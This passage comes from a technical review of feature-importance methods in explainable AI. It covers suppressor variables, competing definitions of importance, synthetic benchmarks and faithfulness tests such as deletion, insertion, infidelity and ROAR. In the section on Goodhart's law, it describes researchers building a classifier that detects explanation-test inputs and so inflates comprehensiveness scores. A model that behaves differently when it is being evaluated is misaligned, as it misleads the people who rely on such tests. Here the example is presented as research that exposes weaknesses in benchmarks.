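They conclude that these measures cannot reliably serve their intended purposes. For example, a doctor might reject an accurate model because it appears to base its diagnosis on an irrelevant measurement. A patient who followed a counterfactual explanation might change a suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the disease.

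The worked example establishes the third premise. The second is open to objection, because features can jointly determine a target without being individually associated with it. In the earlier product example, a method with the association property cannot credit either input. A scientist looking for genes that cause a disease only in combination would want to find both, and Haufe and colleagues themselves list such interactions among the discoveries people hope to make.

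Martin and Haufe accept that measuring features one at a time is not enough, and they use the product of two inputs to show this. Their example, as printed, uses inputs of 0 or 1, each of which is associated with the product, but the argument holds for inputs of −1 or 1.

### The argument for what the model computes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from a different question, namely why an algorithm produced a particular output. Their argument also has three premises:

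1. The inputs of an algorithm cause its output, whatever the causal relationships between the corresponding quantities in the real world.
2. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves the other causes alone.
3. When someone sets one input, the others therefore keep their usual joint distribution.

The average should therefore be marginal, as in partial dependence, and not conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation were making SHAP worse.

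The main example is the model s = x₁, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the score is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values computed with marginal averages assign 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. With conditional averages, each input gets 0.25, even though the model does not use x₂.

By this standard, FIRM is wrong to give 0 to the suppressor in the worked example, because raising x₂ by one unit with x₁ fixed lowers the score by 0.71. It is also wrong to assign importance to inputs that the model doesn't use, as it did for near-duplicates.

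To support their argument, Janzing and colleagues generated linear models with three or ten Gaussian inputs and compared Shapley values with each input's weight times its distance from the mean. Shapley values computed with marginal averages came closer to this product than those computed with conditional averages. But for a linear model, this product is the Shapley value with marginal averages, so using it as the standard assumes the definition that the simulations were meant to support.

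### How the two sides answer each other

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They give the example x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is independent of it. The best model is s = x₁ + x₂, which equals y, so its output is independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a weight of 1. They add that the same weights would have a different meaning if the inputs were independent, because the model would then be adding up separate pieces of evidence instead of removing noise.

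The difference matters in audits for discrimination. Suppose that two equally able groups take a hiring test, and a flaw in the test adds 5 points to one group's scores. An accurate model subtracts 5 points for that group. Permutation importance shows that the model relies on group membership, while FIRM gives group membership an importance of 0 because the model's average prediction is the same for both groups. An auditor who removed group membership because of its permutation importance would create a 5-point gap between the groups' average predictions.

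Those who side with Janzing and colleagues can reply that a model's dependence on a suppressor has practical consequences. If the sensor that measures x₂ in the worked example breaks and sends random readings from other cases, the classifier's accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, which is below the 87% it could have achieved without x₂. Permutation importance would have revealed this risk, but FIRM would not.

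They can also reject the first premise of the argument for association, since a measure that describes an algorithm need not be a guide to biology or medicine. Janzing and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about the causal relationships between features in the world. But many users do want to learn about the world, which weakens this reply. Marginal averages are also vulnerable to extrapolation errors.

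The criticism that FIRM assigns importance to features the model does not use is harder for its defenders to answer. The association property permits this but does not require it, so it cannot justify FIRM's behaviour. A defender would have to argue that the unused feature is worth knowing about because it is a proxy for one the model does use.

No measure can satisfy both sides on suppressors, because one side requires the score of x₂ in the worked example to be zero and the other requires it to be nonzero. An analyst therefore has to choose between the two requirements.

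### Relative Feature Importance

Some measures require the analyst to make part of this choice explicitly. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) generalises permutation importance by letting the analyst choose a set of features, G, whose relationship with the feature of interest stays intact. Relative Feature Importance (RFI) uses the same formula as permutation importance, but draws the feature's replacement values from its distribution given the features in G. These values are otherwise unrelated to the target and the remaining inputs.

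If G is empty, RFI is ordinary permutation importance. If G contains all the other inputs, the result is conditional permutation importance, which measures what a feature contributes beyond the rest. For the worked example, the scores are:

| Features in G | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| The other input | 1.41 | 0.34 |

Conditional permutation still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, because x₂ is informative about z once x₁ is known. If both inputs are high, for instance, x₁ is probably high because of noise. König and colleagues prove that when G contains all the other inputs, a nonzero score implies that the feature and the target are dependent given those inputs. When G contains fewer features, the score can also be nonzero because the permutation breaks a correlation between inputs.

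RFI is always zero for an input the model doesn't use, whatever G contains, so it avoids one of FIRM's two supposed mistakes. The table shows how the measures treat the two disputed kinds of feature in linear models. "Coefficient times correlation" is the method from the literature on shares of explained variance. The entry for FIRM in the middle column assumes the best possible model.

| Measure | Read by the model but not associated with the target | Associated with the target but not read |
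|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, partial dependence, SHAP with marginal averages | Nonzero | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | Nonzero | 0 |
| SHAP with conditional averages | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| FIRM | 0 | Nonzero |
| Coefficient times correlation | 0 | 0 |

The product of a feature's coefficient and its correlation with the target is zero unless the model uses the feature and the feature is correlated with the target. This measure would suit someone who wants importance to require both conditions and can accept negative shares.

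The set G can even include variables that the model never received. In one simulation, König and colleagues trained a linear model on three inputs and left out a variable C that affects the target. The input x₁ is independent of C, x₂ affects the target directly but also depends on C, and x₃ is related to the target only through C. Their equations imply the following scores:

| Input | Permutation importance | RFI with C in G |
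|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| x₂ | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| x₃ | 1.1 | 0 |

The comparison shows that x₃ matters to the model only as a substitute for C, and that more than half of the importance of x₂ comes from its link to C. The same method works for suppressors. If someone had recorded the noise in the minimal example separately, putting it in G would reduce the importance of x₂ to zero.

König and colleagues also use RFI to look for indirect discrimination. A lender might leave a protected attribute such as sex out of its model, but other inputs can act as proxies for it. If adding the attribute to G lowers an input's score, that input is correlated with the attribute. The auditor can first put variables that acceptably explain the correlation in G, so that any further drop reflects a link those variables don't explain.

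Sampling from a conditional distribution is difficult when there are many continuous inputs, and errors in the sampling affect the scores. A score of zero may mean either that the feature adds nothing or that the model failed to learn what it adds.

### Setting features in the world

The method that Martin and Haufe propose, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), credits informative features for the help they get from suppressors. An ordinary Shapley value with conditional averages measures how much learning one feature changes the expected target when the values of other features are already known. In cc-Shapley, someone has set those other features to their values instead of observing them:

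E[Y | x_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means that an outside intervention fixes the features in S. In the breakfast example, artificially setting a patient's glucose to 135 would provide no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate intake no longer helps explain the reading and gets a score of 0. Glucose is still informative, and it is more informative when carbohydrate intake is fixed.

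Janzing and colleagues also argue from interventions, but reach the opposite conclusion about suppressors. They intervene on the numbers that enter an algorithm, while Martin and Haufe intervene on the quantities those numbers measure.

In a second synthetic example, a high body mass index (BMI) was associated with a higher risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values gave high BMI a negative contribution because the calculation also included two blood sugar measurements that both BMI and diabetes affect. Its cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each, and measured how adding a second feature changed the coefficient of the first. When the second feature was mostly a common effect of the first feature and the target, observing the second feature usually changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it did not.

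The main drawback of cc-Shapley is that the analyst needs to know which features affect which. In the linear simulations, an algorithm inferred this from the data, but in general it requires expert knowledge. The calculation also requires two fitted models for every feature and every subset of the others, and with eight features there are 128 subsets per feature. cc-Shapley describes how features relate to the target, so it does not show what an already trained model computes.

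### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test how measures treat suppressors by generating data in which they know which features carry the signal. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues created 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, for several levels of signal strength. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the pattern from the upper left. The images also contained correlated noise.

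They trained linear classifiers and used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked signal pixels above the others. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well. FIRM and the pattern came close to 1, as did two extensions of the pattern to neural networks. Permutation importance and LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left, which contained only signal. A suppressor can therefore outrank a feature that is associated with the target.

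This benchmark defines a correct answer as association with the target, so it does not settle the dispute. Permutation importance scores badly partly because it measures the model's dependence on suppressors, which is correct by the standard of Janzing and colleagues. The data also suit FIRM, because the test used FIRM's exact formula for linear models with Gaussian inputs.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. It used datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which a classifier had to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. The shapes had fixed positions in some problems and random positions and rotations in another. In the "XOR" problem, every image contained both shapes, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it). The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed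 noise or photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors.

The test covered 16 methods and three types of model. In most cases, the methods assigned a smaller share of importance to the shapes when the background was smoothed, and no method was best in every case. A simple edge detector, which uses only the image, beat nearly all of them on smoothed backgrounds when the shapes moved or the problem was XOR. The extensions of the pattern did well on the linear problem but not on most of the nonlinear ones.

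Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes to keep the classifiers accurate, and the shapes were often fainter on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. For the moving shapes, the signal setting was 0.375 on smoothed backgrounds and 0.575 on independent noise, so suppressors may not account for all of the decline. The XOR problem used the same setting for both backgrounds, but no single pixel in it is associated with the class. The benchmark still counts the shapes' pixels as important, which is sensible but contradicts the association property.

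### Attempts to remove the false credit

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the pattern to individual predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first obtains local weights from a technique such as LIME. It then measures how each feature varies with the local linear model's output across training examples near the input. A feature that only cancels noise should not vary with that output.

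They illustrate the method with three inputs:

x₁ = a + d

x₂ = b − d

x₃ = d

The target is the sign of ab, and d is noise. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals ab. The gradient of this product with respect to x₃ is a − b, so gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor x₃. PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

The proof that its score is exactly zero uses the correlations in the whole dataset, but in a very small neighbourhood the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so the method returns the original weights. The neighbourhood must therefore be large enough to show how the noise is shared but small enough to explain one prediction. With carefully tuned settings, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods in tests on the XAI-TRIS images and reduced the importance assigned to irrelevant pixels.

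Another remedy is to remove the correlations between inputs before training, which is called whitening. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this approach. In the worked example, the result depends on how the analyst removes the correlation. If the analyst keeps x₂ and replaces x₁ with the part of it that x₂ cannot predict, the best model gives x₂ a weight of zero. If the analyst instead keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with the part that x₁ cannot predict, the new second input contains some of the signal and gets a nonzero weight. Both methods remove the correlation, but the analyst must already know which input is the suppressor to choose the right one.

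### Salient features

A recent experiment suggests that importance maps for images may depend less on either kind of importance than both sides assume. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They prepared the training images in three ways:

- A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative about the class.
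- The watermark appeared on half of the images of each animal, so it was uninformative.
- No image had a watermark.

The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well they separated dogs from cats, was 0.92 on test images similar to the training images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. If importance maps reflected what a network had learned, the maps for these networks should have given the watermark far more importance than the maps for the other networks did.

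The five methods tested, including integrated gradients and LRP, highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those trained on images without watermarks. Whether a test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of the watermark area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

This is strong evidence that such maps are not a reliable guide to association with the target. It is weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about the networks, because an unfamiliar watermark can still affect a network's output. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when half of the test images had one. But the methods gave watermarks much less importance when bright areas had small input values instead of large ones, so the maps depend partly on how the image file represents brightness.

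## Testing whether a ranking is faithful to the model

A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the behaviour of the model it explains, even if it does not look sensible to a person. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road underneath them, a faithful map of a car photograph highlights the road. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a test based on boxes drawn around the cars would give this map a lower score for doing so.

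Researchers have no known correct ranking to compare against for a real model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Knowing the model's formula is not enough either, because importance measures give conflicting results even for linear models with two inputs. Researchers therefore test rankings indirectly, by altering the input and checking whether the score changes as the ranking implies.

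### Deletion and insertion on four features

The insertion area, which Ra-NEM optimises, is the average of c(k), the score when only the k highest-ranked features are present. The deletion area instead averages r(k), the score after removing those k features:

deletion area = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(d)] / d

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of a model with four features, A to D. The model's score depends on which features are present, and adding a feature never lowers it. The table omits two pairs that the example does not need.

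| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

For the ranking ABCD, removing A lowers the score from 20 to 8. Removing B as well lowers it to 6, and removing C lowers it to 0, where it stays after D is removed. The area is the average of 8, 6, 0 and 0, which is 3.5. The same steps give the areas for two other rankings.

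| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion area | Insertion curve | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 8, 6, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 1, 19, 20 | 10 |
| BCAD | 17, 5, 0, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 7, 19, 20 | 11.5 |
| CDAB | 18, 1, 0, 0 | 4.75 | 0, 6, 17, 20 | 10.75 |

Deletion ranks ABCD best and BCAD worst, and insertion ranks the three in reverse order. Removing A from the full input lowers the score by 12 points, more than removing any other feature, so a ranking that starts with A does well under deletion. But A and B together score only 1, so a ranking that starts with them does badly under insertion.

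The combined score from the Ra-NEM tests (insertion area minus deletion area) is 6.5 for ABCD and 6 for each of the others, which hides the conflict. Møller and colleagues show that the two areas are equivalent if deletion removes the lowest-ranked features first and both curves use the same replacement values. They are not equivalent in the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked features first.

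For images, the result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region onto a blank canvas creates sharp edges that can make a classifier predict a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids these edges and gave every method a higher score. For deletion, they kept constant values because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices make the curves respond more strongly, but neither follows from a definition of what it means to remove a pixel.

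*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that the insertion and deletion curves suit different kinds of map. Insertion starts from an image far from the original, so a map that spreads importance widely scores well because it adds useful secondary details early, while deletion suits sharper maps. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does well under insertion and why its own method, which is based on the same dependence measure as kernel MFI, does best under deletion. The paper prefers deletion because the altered images stay close to the original, but this is true only of the early steps, since both curves run between a full image and an empty one.

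### Most relevant first

Deletion curves grew out of a test by Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They knew of no earlier work on how to judge the quality of such maps objectively. Their procedure, "most relevant first", divides an image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaces them with random pixels in ranked order. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

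AOPC = Σ [s(x) − s(x_k)] / (L + 1)

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, and x_k is the image after k replacements. A large area means the score falls quickly.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced 100 squares in each image, about 16% of it, with random pixels. They repeated each run ten times to average out the randomness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the largest area over the perturbation curve on all three datasets. Ranking squares by gradients did worse than a random order on one dataset. The classifier had learned from a different collection of photographs, and Samek and colleagues suspected that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images. The test itself may be unreliable for the same reason, because images with 100 squares of random pixels are also unfamiliar to the classifier.

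### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Yeh and colleagues proposed a test that uses the importance scores themselves as well as their order. Let φ be the list of importance scores and I a random change that the analyst subtracts from the input. The scores predict that the output will fall by φ·I, the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

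infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for a selected set of features R, such as the most important words in a review:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good ranking has low sufficiency, because the selected features alone almost reproduce the original score, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls without them. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because lower values are better, and some papers reverse its sign so that higher is better.

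Shanklin and colleagues apply these formulas to the four-feature model. For infidelity, they remove one feature at a time, which lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For the other two tests, R contains the two highest-ranked features.

| Importance of A, B, C, D | Ranking | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | ABCD | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | BCAD | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
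| 2, 1, 4, 3 | CDAB | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test has a different winner. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the importance scores. Doubling the scores in the first row leaves the ranking unchanged but raises infidelity from 0 to 39.5, the worst value of all. Infidelity is therefore unsuitable for methods such as Ra-NEM, where only the order of the scores is meaningful.

### Inputs the model never saw

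All these tests measure a model's response to altered inputs, so they share the extrapolation problem of permutation importance. A drop in the score may mean that the removed features mattered, or only that the model performs badly on inputs unlike its training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. One network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed largely because the altered photographs were unlike those it had been trained on.

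In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately exploited the same weakness to raise scores. They modified a text classifier by adding a detector for whether the input was an ordinary document, only the words selected as an explanation, or a document with those words removed. The modified classifier kept the original classifier's output for ordinary documents. It assigned full confidence to the predicted class when the input was only the selected words, and zero confidence when those words were removed.

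On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions for ordinary reviews or the words the method selected. The score for randomly selected words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 achieved by the best method with the unaltered classifier. Sufficiency rose much less, because the unaltered classifier was already confident when given only the selected words.

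The altered classifier behaves identically to the original on every document that users care about. Hsia and colleagues thus show that comprehensiveness depends heavily on behaviour that never occurs in use. This holds even if the altered classifier counts as a different model and the test correctly reports how it treats incomplete text. Their result does not show that classifiers acquire such detectors through ordinary training.

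### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

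If a ranking is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest and retraining the model should make accuracy fall sharply. Because the new model has learned from images with missing pixels, its accuracy should depend less on how strange those images look. This test requires a lot of computation. One study covered 18 methods, three datasets and five levels of removal, and trained every model five times.

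Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals) did no better than a random ranking. Combining 15 noisy estimates helped only when the method averaged their squares or took their variance, and a plain average did worse than a single estimate.

The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a retrained model, while the ranking describes the original. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical and the model is s = x₁. A perfect ranking puts x₁ first, but a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ and lose no accuracy. Putting x₁ first therefore does not improve the ranking's ROAR score.

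Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once the last copy of the information is gone. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model.

Their own validation experiment shows that the two questions can have different answers. They generated 16 features, of which four carried information about the class, and trained a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed. They took this as evidence that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, so the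 model could use the other 12 as suppressors to cancel it, and removing them damaged the original model. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model used those 12 features, even though ROAR correctly showed that they carried no information about the class.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes that a retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method always removes the exact outline of a bird, the shape of the hole still shows that the image contained a bird.

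ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two rankings that use no information about the model. One removed scattered random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle. On photographs of birds, with half of each image removed, retrained models reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. ROAR therefore gives the rectangle ranking a much better score, even though neither ranking uses information about the model.

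Song and colleagues then smoothed the maps from several methods with a blur that used neither the image nor the model. The blur could not add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such side effects, gave similar results, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons.

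Smoothing can make a noisy map more accurate without adding information, just as averaging repeated measurements does, so some of the improvements may be genuine. The comparison between random pixels and random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because those rankings contain no signal for smoothing to recover.

### ROAR on tabular data

Tabular data has no neighbouring pixels from which to infer a removed value, so ROAR might separate methods more clearly there. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five methods on the Adult Income and Credit Card Default datasets. For each method, Katakam averaged the importance scores over the training cases, replaced the top 5% to 50% of features with their means, and retrained a neural network. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better.

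| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The areas under the curve for the best and worst methods differ by about 0.007 on the first dataset and 0.009 on the second. Because the curve covers removals from 0% to 50%, doubling an area gives the average accuracy. On Adult Income, average accuracy was 78.8% for the best ranking and 80.1% for the worst, compared with 81.5% with all features intact. From the first dataset to the second, integrated gradients fell from first to fourth and LIME rose from third to first.

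Katakam concludes that no method wins by a meaningful margin and that all five identify comparably important features. The results support the first conclusion better than the second because they do not include a random ranking. The methods could be equally good, or ROAR could fail to distinguish good rankings from bad ones on these data.

### Randomised models

A check that takes less computation is to replace the trained model's weights with random numbers and compute the ranking again. This erases what the model learned, so a ranking that depends on the model should change. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods produced visually identical maps before and after this change. Such maps may look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, but they cannot explain what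 the trained model does.

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM with a version of the check, calculating the rank correlation between the maps for the original and randomised models on 100 images. Ra-NEM's average correlation was 0.051, which they count as a pass because it is close to zero. The average was −0.017 for RISE and 0.016 for integrated gradients.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement and doesn't confirm that a method is faithful, because a method that draws new random scores every time also has a correlation near zero. Ra-NEM's result is particularly weak evidence because its ranking network takes the explained model's internal signals as input. Scrambling those signals disrupts the map whether or not the original map was faithful.

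### Models with known relative importance

Yang and Kim created a test in which part of the correct answer is known. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, with every object appearing in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The pasted objects should matter more to the first network than to the second.

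They checked this by removing the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The exact importance of the objects is unknown, but any good method should give them more importance in the object network than in the scene network. Unlike ROAR, this comparison doesn't require retraining for each method, and it uses images like those in the training data.

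Yang and Kim defined three measures:

- **Model contrast** is the average importance of the object's pixels in the object network minus their average importance in the scene network.
- **Input dependence** is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives a region less importance when it contains a pasted object than when it shows the original scene.
- **Input independence** is the share of images in which a region's importance changes by less than 10% when Yang and Kim add a dog-shaped patch that they have adjusted to leave the network's output almost unchanged.

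Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, did well on all three. Simple gradients did well on the last two but had low model contrast. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguished between the networks, and its maps always showed the dog's edges. Most of the other methods, including integrated gradients, gave much more importance to the adjusted patch in over 80% of images.

In a finer test, Yang and Kim varied how many of the ten scene types contained a dog during training. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had contained dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when every scene type had. Grad-CAM followed this trend closely, while guided backpropagation barely changed.

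The dog patch is the least convincing of the three tests. An unchanged output means only that the patch has no net effect. The patch may have covered some evidence for the class and added equally strong evidence of its own, in which case a faithful map could highlight the patch. The comparison between two networks does not have this problem, but it tests only whether a method gets the direction of one large difference right.

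Synthetic data can provide a more complete set of correct answers to check a ranking against. Katakam generated classes from known formulas and calculated each feature's true importance for every case. In a problem with interactions, the rank correlation with true importance ranged from 0.230 for LIME to 0.534 for AGOP-IxG. But Katakam defined true importance for this problem as the input times its gradient, which suits gradient methods such as AGOP-IxG. The true importance also came from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network, which reproduced the classes only 84% of the time.

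### Scores that methods train for

The tests become harder to interpret when developers use them as targets. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track quality among methods built for other reasons, but it may stop doing so once developers design methods to raise the score.

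Ra-NEM trains on the insertion curve, and its main evaluation replaces pixels with black or blur, two of the three replacements used in training. A high score therefore shows that the training worked on new images, but it is not independent evidence that the curves measure faithfulness.

Møller and colleagues could reply that anyone who accepts the curves as a definition of faithfulness should want to optimise them, and that Ra-NEM's score then needs no further support. The reply is sound, but it makes the score's value depend entirely on whether the curves are a good definition. A ranking network that learns which groups of pixels keep a classifier confident might also learn mask shapes that mislead the classifier, as in the balloon example. Training with three kinds of replacement makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

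Evidence from other tests would be more persuasive. Fewer pixels had to be removed to change a prediction with Ra-NEM than with the other methods, but that test also removes pixels in ranked order and replaces them with black. Ra-NEM's maps also had the lowest average sensitivity to small amounts of noise in the image, at 0.152 compared with 0.362 for RISE. Low sensitivity is useful, although a map that never changed would have a perfect score. A test on networks with known relative importance, such as Yang and Kim's, would be more independent.

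### When two tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score, input and pair of explanations for which the tests rank the two explanations' faithfulness in opposite orders.

In the four-feature model, BCAD selects B and C, while CDAB selects C and D. Keeping only B and C gives a score of 7, and keeping only C and D gives 6. Sufficiency is therefore 13 for BCAD and 14 for CDAB, which makes BCAD more faithful, since lower sufficiency is better. Removing B and C leaves a score of 5, but removing C and D leaves only 1. CDAB is therefore more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better, with 19 to BCAD's 15.

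Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in a common form to find the source of such conflicts. Each test requires choosing which altered inputs to use (the comparisons), which response counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results (the aggregation). The table describes six of the tests. Faithfulness correlation, by Bhatt and colleagues, compares the total importance of randomly chosen features with the effect of replacing them.

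| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Small error in the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Drop in score, paired with the set's total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Large drop in score | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top regions removed step by step | Large drop in score | Average |
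| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | High remaining score | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | High score | Average |

ROAR does not fit this form, because it changes the model as well as the input.

### Incomplete definition or poor measurement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because people share one idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. They favor this explanation over two others, that people have rival ideas of faithfulness or that they measure the same quantity with different errors. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list that names B and C is not definite, because it could mean either that the score would fall without them or that they are enough to produce a high score. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests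 the second.

On this view, the general idea of faithfulness is too vague to yield one correct test, and it would be a mistake to look for one. The analyst has to decide what faithfulness means in each case by considering what the explanation is for.

Other researchers see the disagreement as a sign that some tests are unreliable. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between popular faithfulness measures. A method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another, and some results depended strongly on settings that the original papers did not document. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues would instead choose the test that matches the explanation's purpose and justify that choice.

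The four-feature example supports Shanklin and colleagues. Its formulas give exact results with no sampling error, so better measurement could not remove the conflict. Their broader argument is weaker. They point out that all eight tests evaluate explanations using the model's scores for original and altered inputs, but they included only tests that work this way. Rewriting a test in their form also does not show that it measures anything useful, since a badly designed test can have an exact formula.

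The findings of Song and colleagues are hard to explain as a difference in purpose, because no obvious use of an explanation would make a random rectangle more faithful than random pixels. The two views can therefore both be right about different tests. To tell the cases apart, one can decide what the explanation claims and then vary a detail that the claim does not mention, such as the replacement colour. If the order of the methods changes, the test has a measurement problem. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement values can be either part of the claim or a matter of measurement.

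### Reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to credit denials in the United States, where the law requires lenders to give applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but does not prescribe a method for choosing them.

In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which factors to name in the notice sent to a declined credit applicant. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this choice also maximises a version of faithfulness correlation,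 so the procedure implicitly tests faithfulness.

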